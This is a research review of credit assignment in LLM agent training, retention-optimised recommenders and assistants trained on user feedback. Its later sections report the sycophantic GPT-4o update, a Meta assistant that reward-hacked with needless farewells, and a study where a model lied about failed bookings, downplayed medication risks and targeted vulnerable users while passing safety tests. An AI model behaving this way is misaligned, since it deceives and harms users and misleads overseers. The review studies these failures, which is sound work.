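*GraphHCA* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses the other side of the equation, which needs only the chance of success in each situation. It combines a group of attempts into a graph by merging identical situations. Success is worth 1, failure is worth 0, and every other situation is worth 0.95 times the average value of the situations that followed it. The factor of 0.95 penalises detours. If a situation leads equally often to two others worth 0.8 and 0.4, its value is 0.57. A step's credit is the logarithm of the ratio of the new value to the old one, so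 the credit is 0.34 for moving to the better situation and −0.35 for moving to the worse one.

When Zhu and colleagues valued each situation by the best continuation seen from it instead of the average, success on household tasks fell from 95.7% to 90.1%. The calculations add less than 0.1% to the running time. However, the derivation assumes that an action in a given situation always has the same result, and the method needs the same situations to come up repeatedly.

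A score based on only a few visits to a situation is unreliable, so *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a method, GACA, that varies the weight of the step score. The weight depends on how surprising, or improbable, the model's response was compared with the average for that attempt. The step score gets a weight of 0.75 for an average response, with the rest going to the score for the whole attempt, and all the weight for a response at least twice as surprising. The reasoning is that a surprising response suggests the agent had real alternatives, so its choice is more likely to have affected the outcome.

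Agents that search through documents seldom reach exactly the same situation twice. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, measure progress by how predictable the correct answer has become. After each turn, a frozen copy of the original model reads the record so far, and the researchers calculate the average log-probability that it assigns to the correct answer. Let $d_k$ be the distance of that figure from zero after turn $k$, plus a small constant. The credit for the turn is

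$$\log\frac{d_{k-1}}{d_k}$$

A turn that halves the distance gets a credit of 0.69, whether the distance falls from 4 to 2 or from 0.2 to 0.1, and a turn that adds nothing gets zero. As in RUDDER, credits cancel over a detour, so a detour that ends at the distance where it began gets no net credit. A search may only produce a link to the page that contains the answer, so TRACE averages the credit over three turns to give the search a share. TRACE can also credit progress in a group where every attempt fails, whereas HCAPO and GraphHCA need at least one success.

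### Results on ALFWorld and WebShop

ALFWorld simulates household tasks in text, with up to 50 steps per task. WebShop simulates an online shop where the agent has to find and buy a suitable product, in up to 15 steps in the GACA experiments. The table gives success rates for Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, next to each paper's GRPO baseline.

| Method and model size | ALFWorld, GRPO | ALFWorld, new method | WebShop, GRPO | WebShop, new method |
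|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAPO, 1.5B | 72.8% | 87.0% | 56.8% | 68.5% |
| HCAPO, 7B | 77.6% | 91.4% | 66.1% | 73.8% |
| GraphHCA, 1.5B | 71.1% | 95.7% | 64.1% | 81.3% |
| GraphHCA, 7B | 73.4% | 96.9% | 75.4% | 82.4% |
| GACA, 1.5B | 72.8% | 96.9% | 56.8% | 81.0% |
| GACA, 7B | 77.6% | 98.2% | 66.1% | 83.6% |

Every method beats its GRPO baseline by a wide margin, but the baselines vary a lot. For the 7B model on WebShop, Tan and colleagues quote an earlier GRPO result of 66.1%, while Zhu and colleagues report 75.4%. This 9.3-point difference is larger than HCAPO's gain over its baseline, and HCAPO's score of 73.8% is below the higher baseline.

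The gains are also smaller over GiGPO, a 2025 method that already gave each step its own credit by comparing actions taken in the same situation. With the 7B model, HCAPO beat the GiGPO figures that Tan and colleagues quote by 0.6 points on ALFWorld and 1.0 on WebShop. GraphHCA beat GiGPO on the same two benchmarks by 3.1 and 0.4 points with the 7B model, and by 6.2 and 7.1 with the smaller one. Most of the improvement over GRPO therefore seems to come from scoring steps separately, and the exact formula matters less, at least for the larger model.

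GACA's ALFWorld figure for the 1.5B model comes from the best checkpoint in a run of 300 updates, twice as many as GraphHCA used. After 150 updates, its success rate was 92.2%. Shuffling GACA's weights among the steps of each attempt lowered the final result from 96.9% to 88.5%, which suggests that it matters which steps get the extra weight. But the researchers trained only one model for each benchmark and size, and their error margins come from repeating the test, not the training. Only nine of the 27 papers on agents that Zhang audited reported repeated training runs, and he considers the experiments too different to rank the methods.

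### Results on longer searches

Tao and colleagues tested TRACE on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult research questions with a fixed collection of documents, and allowed up to 60 tool calls per attempt. Accuracy rose from 30.0% with GRPO to 35.6% with TRACE for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and from 36.4% to 42.6% for a 30-billion-parameter one. A version of GiGPO scored below GRPO at both sizes, at 27.7% and 33.0%, so methods that depend on repeated situations may lose their advantage outside small simulations. TRACE needed careful tuning, and spreading credit over too many turns lowered the smaller model's accuracy to 28.9%.

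Better credit assignment made much less difference than other parts of training. On BrowseComp, a related test on the open web, the larger TRACE model scored 12.9%, while Tongyi DeepResearch, a system of the same size with different data and training, scored 43.4%.

*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) has the agent identify the important steps. When the record grows too long, the agent summarises it and cites the turns that contained critical evidence. Since a model could earn extra credit by citing everything, the method compares citations across attempts. A turn cited only in successful attempts gets extra credit, while one cited in both successful and failed attempts gets none. On BrowseComp-Plus, the method beat the strongest baseline by 8.5 points with an 8-billion-parameter model and by 5.6 with a 32-billion-parameter one. The test had only 83 questions, so these leads amount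 to about seven and five questions.

### Published tests and much longer tasks

In an April 2026 survey, since extended to cover papers through July, Zhang reports that researchers have evaluated credit assignment methods on attempts of 5 to 30 turns. TRACE allows up to 60 turns, but some software tasks take more. Zhang expects long tasks to need credit at several levels, such as the plan, its parts and the individual actions, but most existing hierarchies have only two.

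The leading models can already handle long tasks. In May 2026, METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that it completes about half the time. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) notes that researchers dispute how well such figures carry over to real work. Human hours don't convert directly into agent turns, but a 16-hour task would probably take an agent far more than 30 turns.

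The published methods therefore can't explain how laboratories train their best models, and the laboratories keep most of their methods private. Chen and colleagues reviewed 1,547 papers on long tasks and acknowledge that their collection under-represents unpublished industrial work. The laboratories may have found better ways to assign credit, or they may run so many attempts that crude credit assignment is good enough. Zhang found no systematic study of which approach makes better use of a fixed computing budget.

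### Precise credit for a flawed reward

Most of these experiments use tasks whose outcome can be checked, such as whether an object is in the right place or an answer matches the correct one. TRACE works only if the developer already has a short correct answer. The outcome of a personal assistant's work is often subjective or may never become clear, and Zhang considers credit assignment in such cases largely unsolved.

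Better credit assignment helps an agent learn whatever the final reward measures, which can make a flawed reward more harmful. Higher success rates on ALFWorld and WebShop are therefore not evidence that an agent is better aligned with its users. Suppose the final reward is the customer's rating at the end of a chat, and the agent falsely claims that a 4K television has 8K resolution. If the claim raises the predicted rating from 0.5 to 0.9, redistribution gives that sentence a credit of 0.4. GRPO would reward the greeting and the false claim equally, so the agent would probably need more attempts to learn that the false claim raised the rating. For a similar reason, MONA stops later rewards from reaching earlier steps.

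Step scores can also make this kind of failure harder to detect. Chen and colleagues warn that developers may train and evaluate agents with signals that share assumptions about progress. If a judge model counts a confident answer about resolution as progress during training, a similar judge will probably do the same during evaluation.

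## Results of training recommenders for user retention

Retention is a delayed signal that can't be traced to a single recommendation, and it also depends on things outside the app, such as whether the next day is a workday. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes how Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, trained a recommender on retention despite these difficulties. The system, RLUR (Reinforcement Learning for User Retention), is trained to minimise the time until a user returns.

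### How RLUR works

A session starts when a user opens the app and ends when they leave. Each time the app needs more videos, eight existing models predict how the user would react to each candidate, for example by watching for a long time, liking it or following its creator. RLUR chooses a weight between 0 and 4 for each model's prediction, and the app adds up the weighted predictions and shows the six videos with the highest totals.

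When the user comes back, the system records $T_i$, the gap between the last request of session $i$ and the first request of the next session. The policy tries to minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,i-1}\, T_i$$

RLUR uses a value function to estimate the total of future return times. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.95 and applies once per session, not once per request. If each session has 30 requests, a return time five sessions ahead keeps 77% of its weight, whereas discounting at every request would leave less than 0.05%.

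Return times are very noisy, partly because people's habits differ so much. RLUR therefore compares each return time with a prediction. A separate model estimates the probability $p$ that the user will return within $T_\beta$, a cut-off that 60% of return times fall below. The expected return time must then be at least $(1-p)T_\beta$, and RLUR uses this lower bound as its prediction:

$$\text{cost} = \min\left\{\frac{T_i}{(1-p)\,T_\beta},\; 3\right\}$$

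Suppose $T_\beta$ is 20 hours and two users both return after 4 hours. If the first had a 90% chance of returning within 20 hours, the predicted return time is 2 hours and the penalty is 4/2 = 2. If the second had a 20% chance, the predicted return time is 16 hours and the penalty is 4/16 = 0.25. The first session is therefore penalized more, even though both users were away for the same time. Capping the penalty at 3 prevents a two-week absence from having an outsized effect on training.

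Very active users return quickly whatever they see and could dominate the training, so RLUR trains one policy for them and another for less active users.

The delay also means that training has already changed the policy by the time a user's return time is known, hours or days later, so the result may reflect choices the current policy would no longer make. Cai and colleagues found that this made standard training unstable, and they added a term meant to reduce the influence of outdated examples. They also gave the policy an immediate reward to learn from in the meantime, consisting of watch time in seconds plus the number of likes, follows, comments and shares, with a bonus for unfamiliar situations. The policy weights estimated return times and immediate rewards equally, so RLUR optimises retention and engagement together.

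### RLUR's results

Cai and colleagues first tested RLUR in a simulator built from KuaiRand, a public dataset that records several sessions for each user. A basic version that counted only the next return time achieved next-day retention of 59.6%. Counting later return times as well raised retention by 0.5 percentage points, to 60.1%, and adding the methods for noise, bias and delay raised it by another 1.7 points, to 61.8%.

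In the live test, the comparison group used the cross-entropy method (CEM), which tries many settings, keeps the best and searches near them. After about 100 days, users with RLUR opened the app 0.45% more often, and the number of daily active users was 0.2% higher. Next-day retention was 0.053% higher and seven-day retention was 0.063% higher.

The retention figures rose slowly for 80 days and then sharply until day 100, so a two-month test would have missed most of the gain. Cai and colleagues don't explain the sharp rise or report group sizes or margins of error, saying only that a 0.01% change in retention is statistically significant on short-video platforms. They also don't say which measure CEM was optimising in the live test, so the gain may come from the new reward, the new algorithm or both.

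### GFN4Retention and AURO

Two later systems keep RLUR's basic design, in which a policy chooses the weights for existing predictions. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling User Retention through Generative Flow Networks*, introduced GFN4Retention. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the session with the highest reward, but GFN4Retention tries to produce sessions in proportion to their reward, so a session with twice the reward should come up twice as often. This keeps the recommendations varied while the system is still learning what works. The reward for a session is

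$$\mathcal{R}\, e^{\alpha \sum_t r_t}$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is 1 divided by the return time, $r_t$ is the immediate reward at step $t$, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. In a simulator, removing the immediate rewards and training on retention alone made return times 4.7% longer, presumably because a single signal per session was too little to learn from.

*AURO* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) addresses the fact that users' habits keep changing. On the large short-video platform where the method was tested, the share of users who came back the next day was about 70% in one week and 81% in another. The method adds a network that groups situations by how well the policy is expected to do in them, which helps the policy detect when conditions have changed. It also tries new settings more cautiously, by generating several candidates and using the one with the highest estimated value.

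| System | Compared with | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLUR | CEM | Next-day retention | +0.053% |
| GFN4Retention, first ranking stage | Fixed weights | Next-day retention | +0.015% |
| GFN4Retention, second ranking stage | Another reinforcement learning system | Next-day retention | +0.002% |
| AURO | RLUR | Return rate averaged over 7 days | +0.014% |

In the third row, replacing an existing reinforcement learning system made no clear difference to overall retention. Liu and colleagues report gains of 0.015%, which was statistically significant, and 0.002%, which was not. Among less active users, they report significant gains of 0.069% at the first stage and 0.056% at the second.

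AURO's result is harder to interpret. In a two-week test with about 25 million active users a day, Xue and colleagues report a retention gain of 0.138 per thousand, plus or minus 0.089, but don't specify what the margin represents. The gain is significant if the margin is a 95% confidence interval, but if it is a standard error, the gain is only about 1.6 standard errors and could well be chance. AURO also did hardly better on retention than ESCP, a general-purpose algorithm that gained 0.123 per thousand in the same test. It improved other measures more clearly, including clicks and comments.

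The same experiment had a second near-null result, from comparing RLUR with TD3, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Cai and colleagues had left TD3 out of their live test because its training was unstable. Xue and colleagues did test it, and found that retention differed between the two by 0.041 per thousand, plus or minus 0.148. Users spent slightly less time in the app with TD3, but there was no sign that RLUR's special methods retained more of them.

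Gains were much larger in simulators than in live tests. In Xue and colleagues' simulator, next-day retention was 82.4% with AURO and 76.5% with RLUR. AURO's live gain over RLUR was hundreds of times smaller, although the two measures differ slightly.

### Why such small gains count

On a platform with 100 million daily users, raising next-day retention by 0.015 percentage points brings back 15,000 more people the next day. Some of them also return the day after, so the effect accumulates. Suppose a fixed number of new and lapsed users arrives each day, and a share $r$ of each day's users returns the next day. The number of daily users then settles at the number of arrivals divided by $1-r$. If $r$ rises from 75% to 75.053%, the number of daily users eventually rises by 0.21%, close to the 0.2% that Kuaishou reported, though the match depends on the assumed 75%.

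*Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports that weekly retention rose by 0.021% in a test on 20% of Kuaishou's short-video users. The paper equates a gain of about that size with millions of additional active users. A 0.021% gain directly adds only 21,000 people for every 100 million, so the paper's figure probably counts the same people on many different days.

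Detecting such small effects takes a very large sample. If each user provides one yes-or-no result and 75% return, a company needs about 130 million users in each group to detect a change of 0.015 percentage points with 80% power at the 5% significance level. Detecting a change of 0.053 percentage points takes about 10 million per group. Companies need fewer users if they observe each one on many days and adjust for earlier habits, but a university or a small competitor could not realistically repeat the test.

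Even the largest platforms can struggle to detect changes in retention. In a four-week Google experiment on a service with billions of users, Chang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Recency Dropout for Recurrent Recommender Systems*, found a 0.05% rise in daily active users, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.00% to 0.09%. They hid up to nine of each user's latest activities during training, so that the model would give more weight to older interests, and left the reward unchanged. A company may therefore be able to bring users back more often by improving how its model represents their interests, without training on retention.

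Outsiders can't verify most of these figures because the data are private. Companies also have little reason to publish a system that failed. RLUR, GFN4Retention and AURO share an author, Qingpeng Cai of Kuaishou, so they aren't three independent confirmations.

### Spotify's narrower reward

Spotify avoided part of the measurement problem by rewarding a return to a particular podcast instead of a return to the app. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2024), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, compare learning from app-level outcomes to measuring how one unhealthy meal affects a person's lifetime health. In their offline experiments, focusing on individual podcasts reduced the data needed by a factor of up to 120,000.

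Their model values a recommendation by multiplying two quantities: how much it raises the chance that the user plays the show today, and how much playing it today raises the number of days they will play it later. For shows the user has never tried, this simplifies to the formula Spotify later used in its test of impatient bandits. The researchers estimated the second quantity from people who had discovered each show at least 60 days earlier. They could easily attribute discoveries to recommendations because people who didn't see a recommendation were about a tenth as likely to discover the show.

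The first A/B test ran in 12 markets. Each user saw one recommendation on a home-page banner, and Spotify tracked their listening for 60 days. The control group saw the show they were most likely to play immediately. For 37% of users, every version of the system chose the same show. Among the rest, people in the long-term group spent 81% more minutes on the recommended show and played it on 32% more days, although fewer of them tried it.

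A second test applied the long-term ranking to a whole shelf of podcasts for nine weeks. In week 8, users in the long-term group spent 1.7% more minutes listening to podcasts across the app. This is better evidence than the banner result that the new listening didn't just replace other podcasts, but it could still have replaced music. The gain took many weeks to develop, as RLUR's had.

Both groups in these tests used the same model of immediate listening, but only the long-term group's ranking also included the prediction of later listening. The improvement therefore comes from the new objective rather than a generally better algorithm. The tests don't show whether more people kept using Spotify.

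Pinterest took a similar approach in *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), which describes a model trained to predict whether users will come back to the images they save. In a two-month test with about 12 million users in each group, clicks on revisited images rose by 0.95% to 1.42%, and the gain was larger over seven days than on the same day. This result also measures returns to an item rather than to the service.

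### When looking further ahead made results worse

The clearest contrary result comes from a study using public data. *Towards Validating Long-Term User Feedbacks in Interactive Recommendation Systems* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) compared five reinforcement learning models with a greedy model, which recommends whatever has the highest predicted rating now. It used four sets of film ratings that are common in tests of recommenders. The original users could not be asked about new recommendations, so a simulator trained on the ratings predicted their answers. Each simulated user started with 40 real ratings and then received 40 recommendations.

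| Dataset | Average rating, greedy model | Average rating, best reinforcement learning model | Greedy choice as a share of the best sequence found |
|---|---|---|---|
| EachMovie | 5.116 | 5.079 | 99.6% |
| MovieLens-1M | 4.680 | 4.689 | 98.4% |
| MovieLens-20M | 4.536 | 4.483 | 99.8% |
| Netflix | 4.689 | 4.655 | 99.7% |

The greedy model performed best on three datasets and came very close to the best result on the fourth. Raising the discount factor from 0 to 0.99, which gives future rewards more weight, reduced the total reward that the reinforcement learning models earned.

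Lee and colleagues suspected that the datasets contain almost no long-term effects. If one recommendation barely changes the rating of the next, a model that estimates future reward adds noise and learns nothing useful. They tested this with beam search, which builds many sequences of recommendations in the simulator and keeps the ten best at each step. Always choosing the recommendation with the highest immediate reward earned at least 98.4% as much as the best sequence it found (last column of the table). The largest gap was on MovieLens-1M, the only dataset where a reinforcement learning model came first.

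Beam search can miss long-term effects because it drops sequences that start badly, even if they would do better later. The simulator can also reproduce only the effects that appear in the ratings, and film ratings don't show whether anyone stayed with a service because of its recommendations. The study is strong evidence that these datasets are unsuitable for testing long-term recommendation, but it provides little evidence about whether real users respond to long-term recommendation.

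A new algorithm can therefore beat older ones on MovieLens without being any better at planning ahead. Lee and colleagues recommend that researchers first check a dataset with beam search and always include a greedy baseline. Researchers have continued to use MovieLens-1M to study retention. Xue and colleagues, for example, assumed that a higher film rating meant an earlier return, and converted the ratings into retention rewards. AURO scored 1.798 and RLUR 1.784, but the margins of error were several times larger than the difference.

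*RecoMind* (2025) tested a reinforcement learning policy live against a greedy, one-step policy on 40 million users of a video streaming service. All the reported kinds of user feedback increased with the reinforcement learning policy, with p-values below 0.01. The system optimised satisfaction within a session, so the test supports looking several recommendations ahead but doesn't show that users came back more often.

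### A session-level estimate from 2026

Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026), in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction*, also optimized for rewards later in a session, training a music recommender on a public dataset of five billion interactions. The recommender earned 1 point for a like and 0.1 for a track played in full. A discount factor of 0.9 per track gave an effective horizon of about ten tracks. They compared it with two models of the same design, one trained to predict the next track and the other to predict the next track that the user would like or play in full.

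The evidence is an offline estimate. A model predicts how listeners would have reacted to the new recommendations, and the researchers correct its predictions using real reactions, giving more weight to tracks that the new policy would choose more often. The new policy would have earned an estimated 0.631 points per session, 2% more than the better baseline's 0.618.

The estimated lead is only 0.2% using the prediction model alone, but 10% using the reweighted real reactions alone. The reweighting method also estimates about 1.31 points for the baseline that mainly imitates the original recommender, although the original earned 0.586 in the data. Matveev and colleagues acknowledge that offline estimates can't replace an A/B test. They didn't include a greedy model trained on the same points, so the lead may come partly from the choice of reward rather than from looking ahead.

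### How much of the gain comes from retention training

The published live tests suggest that training on return times can raise retention by a few hundredths of a percent. Improvements on systems that already use reinforcement learning are even smaller, and some are indistinguishable from zero. Spotify's gains were much larger, but they were in podcast listening.

None of the live tests of app retention isolates the effect of training for retention. RLUR and GFN4Retention both rewarded watch time as well, and the baselines they replaced differed from them in more than the reward. Cai and colleagues compared a short horizon with a longer one in the simulator. They say that 0.95 was the best discount factor in their live system, but give no live figures for other values. Kuaishou could isolate the effect by running RLUR for two random groups of users and leaving the return time out of the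 reward for one group. The test would have to last well over 80 days, since that is when most of RLUR's original gain appeared.

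## Results of training assistants on user reactions

Users of AI assistants produce the same kinds of signal as users of video apps. They press thumbs-up, abandon a conversation or come back the next day, and developers can train on any of these reactions. OpenAI did so in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become much more sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear.

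### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several rewards at once, which reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and popular with users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to ChatGPT added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This reward and the update's other changes, including ones to memory and fresher data, had each looked like an improvement on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

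An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main reward favours an honest answer over a flattering one by 0.30, while the thumbs-up reward favours the flattering answer by 0.20 and another change favours it by 0.15. The honest answer still scores higher with either change alone, but with both, the flattering answer scores 0.05 higher and training starts to push the model towards flattery.

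OpenAI's checks before launch didn't stop the update. Offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good, and the small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process. It decided to trust the users' reactions, which it later called the wrong decision.

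OpenAI says that sycophancy wasn't explicitly flagged in its hands-on testing. But *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), cites three employees who said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss the problem. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal objection. Either way, people who talked to the model at length noticed something that the measurements didn't detect.

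### Why daily return was no better a guide

In an earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily. An obvious way to do that would be to reward the model when users come back, as Kuaishou does with its video recommender.

But the April update had also done well on daily return. OpenAI had narrowed many candidate versions down to a handful and tested them on users. According to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, users preferred the answers of the version that became the update, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. If OpenAI had chosen among the candidates by daily return alone, it would apparently have launched the same model. Training directly on daily return could therefore have rewarded flattery too.

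This is evidence against relying on daily return rates in a test before launch, and weaker evidence against relying on retention over months. Neither of OpenAI's accounts gives the size of the effect or the length of the test. Users might have tired of the flattery eventually, much as Facebook's users seem to have tired of clickbait. Long-term satisfaction could also mean that people still think a month later that the advice was good, whether or not they come back. OpenAI's spokesperson told the reporters that the company watches return rates because they show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. That is probably right for most users, but return rates can also rise because an assistant has become more flattering.

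### Whether user preferences cause sycophancy

Researchers suspected that human ratings encouraged sycophancy well before the GPT-4o update. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2024) found sycophancy in all five assistants it tested, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it, and often gave up correct answers when the user asked "Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

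"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested whether human ratings encourage assistants to agree with users. GPT-4 described 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data in terms of 23 features, such as truthfulness and politeness, and the study then estimated how much each feature affected which answer people preferred. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, and truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred. No single feature changed that probability by more than about six percentage points.

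The reward model behind Claude 2 had a similar weakness. When a user stated a misconception, it scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic one higher 45% of the time. Some kinds of sycophancy rose during reinforcement learning against this reward model, while using it to pick the best of several answers reduced others. Sharma and colleagues also found that the language model was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began.

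*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) followed up that last observation with three small open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. A language model first learns to predict text, then to follow instructions by imitating example answers, and finally trains on preferences. The study measured how often each copy abandoned a correct answer under pressure, echoed the user's opinions, or protected the user's self-image when giving advice. Higher percentages in the table mean more sycophancy.

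| Test | Model | Text prediction only | After instruction training | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons correct answers | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Echoes opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
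| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Protects self-image | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The largest increase after instruction training came from a final round of reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check, which involved no preferences. OLMo 3 echoed opinions 11.7 points more often after that round.

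These results suggest that preference training did not cause most of the sycophancy in these models, but people's preferences could still contribute in two ways. First, developers often use existing assistants to write the example answers for instruction training, and those assistants may already have learned sycophancy from people's ratings. Second, the preference stages used fixed sets of comparisons, while OpenAI added reactions from people who were judging answers to their own questions. Someone who asks about their own business plan has more reason to prefer a flattering reply than someone comparing replies about a stranger's plan.

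Newer models are still sycophantic, and researchers now measure sycophancy in longer conversations and personal advice as well as on factual questions. *ELEPHANT*, the source of the self-image test in the table, is one such benchmark. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites a study by Cheng and colleagues in which AI systems endorsed users' actions more often than humans did, even when those actions were unsafe or unethical.

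### Meta's experiment with heart reactions

The GPT-4o update changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the thumbs-up reward contributed. In a cleaner test by Meta on its own assistant, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*) trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, varying only the weight given to one user reaction.

The reaction was a heart, which users can add to a message by pressing and holding it. Only about 0.1% of the assistant's messages receive one. The researchers chose hearts partly because of their link with retention, defined as being active between 8 and 14 days after first using the assistant. When the share of hearts on a user's first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds of retention were 8% higher. For thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher. The analysis controlled for how much people used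 the assistant on the first day, but people who like chatbots may give more hearts and come back more often whatever the assistant writes.

The team trained a reward model on a million messages to predict the chance that a user would react with a heart. To test the model, they used it to score ten earlier versions of the assistant and compared the scores with changes in hearts from live A/B tests. The correlation was 0.95, so the reward model predicted these changes very well for assistants that had not been trained to score highly on it. The researchers then used it as a reward in training, alongside one for helpfulness and one for safety.

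| Version | Weight on hearts | Hearts in the A/B test | Helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Safety scores also fell, by a similar amount in both new versions. This was partly because people rarely give a heart to a refusal, even when refusing is right. The reward model was also poor at telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones.

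The assistant said "bye" more often because of reward hacking. Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so messages with a farewell were twice as likely as average to get a heart, and the assistant learned to say goodbye even when the user wasn't leaving. In one example, a user typed gibberish several times and got a farewell each time. Both new versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

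The farewells were the most visible fault but probably accounted for few of the extra hearts. If a farewell doubles a message's chance of a heart, raising the share of farewells from 0.72% to 2.8% would add only about 2% to the total. Most of the 28% increase must have come from something else, and the researchers point to a more cheerful tone. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Removing every unnecessary "bye" would therefore leave most of the change in personality.

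The direction of the distortion also depended on the signal. Meta's assistant learned to end conversations because users send heart reactions at the end, while OpenAI's testers complained that HH was too eager to keep conversations going.

Han and colleagues report no effect on retention from the A/B test, and their figures suggest that any effect would have been too small to detect. A 28% rise increases the share of messages with a heart from 0.1% to 0.128%. If their retention analysis measured hearts per message, and if the link between hearts and retention were entirely causal, this increase would raise the odds of retention by about 0.02%. They name retention as a possible future reward but warn that a signal so distant, or one unrelated to particular answers, can be much harder to model.

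### Learning to manipulate the users who reward it

Averages over all users can also hide what an assistant does to a few of them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied this with simulated users, since an experiment on real people would have been unethical. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training. The model talked to simulated users, who rated the conversations. The researchers then trained it to produce more conversations like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst, and repeated the process with the updated model.

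They built four kinds of conversation in which a harmful answer could earn a good rating:

- In therapy-style chats, users wanted support for something destructive, such as returning to drugs.
- In political chats, users wanted agreement, however extreme their views.
- In booking chats, the booking tool failed, but the user couldn't see the error.
- In advice chats, users were unsure about a risky action, such as skipping essential medication, and felt good at first if they went ahead.

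The model learned harmful behaviour in all four settings within a few rounds. It told users that failed bookings had succeeded because, as in the television example, users rated the assistant before they could discover the failure. In the advice chats, it learned to play down the risks of an action so that users would take it, feel pleased and give higher ratings later in the conversation. MONA would remove the reward for those later ratings, but it would not stop an assistant from earning an immediate thumbs-up by encouraging someone who already wants drugs.

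In another version of the therapy chats, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model's notes on each user described the user's character, for example as "gullible" or "independent". After training, the model gave harmful encouragement to the vulnerable 2% and behaved properly with nearly everyone else.

Maximising the average rating should teach a model to encourage only vulnerable users, if it can identify them. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable, and encouragement raises their ratings by 0.5 but lowers everyone else's by 0.5. Encouraging everyone would change the average by $0.02 \times 0.5 - 0.98 \times 0.5 = -0.48$, so a model that couldn't tell users apart would learn not to do it, but one that could would raise the average by $0.02 \times 0.5 = 0.01$ by encouraging only the vulnerable ones. An A/B test would show this as a slight improvement. Training on paid raters'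 judgements gives less opportunity for such targeting, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer.

Williams and colleagues tried two kinds of remedy. The first was to mix ordinary safety data into every round of training. Even when this made up 75% of the training data, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy chats. But it improved the model's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, which made the model look safer than it was. Even without the extra data, the manipulative models often scored no worse on these tests than the original model, because the tests didn't contain the cues that set off the behaviour.

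The second remedy used another language model to veto harmful conversations before they entered the training data. This often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions worked best everywhere. In the booking chats, the veto stopped the assistant from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the assistant learned to steer users away from booking instead. For example, when one user worried that reading subtitles at a film festival would be tiring, the assistant agreed that it could be and suggested trying a shorter film or a trailer before buying a pass. This behaviour was much harder for the veto model to identify as harmful. In the therapy and political chats, the veto model caught most of the harmful conversations, but the assistant still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that got through.

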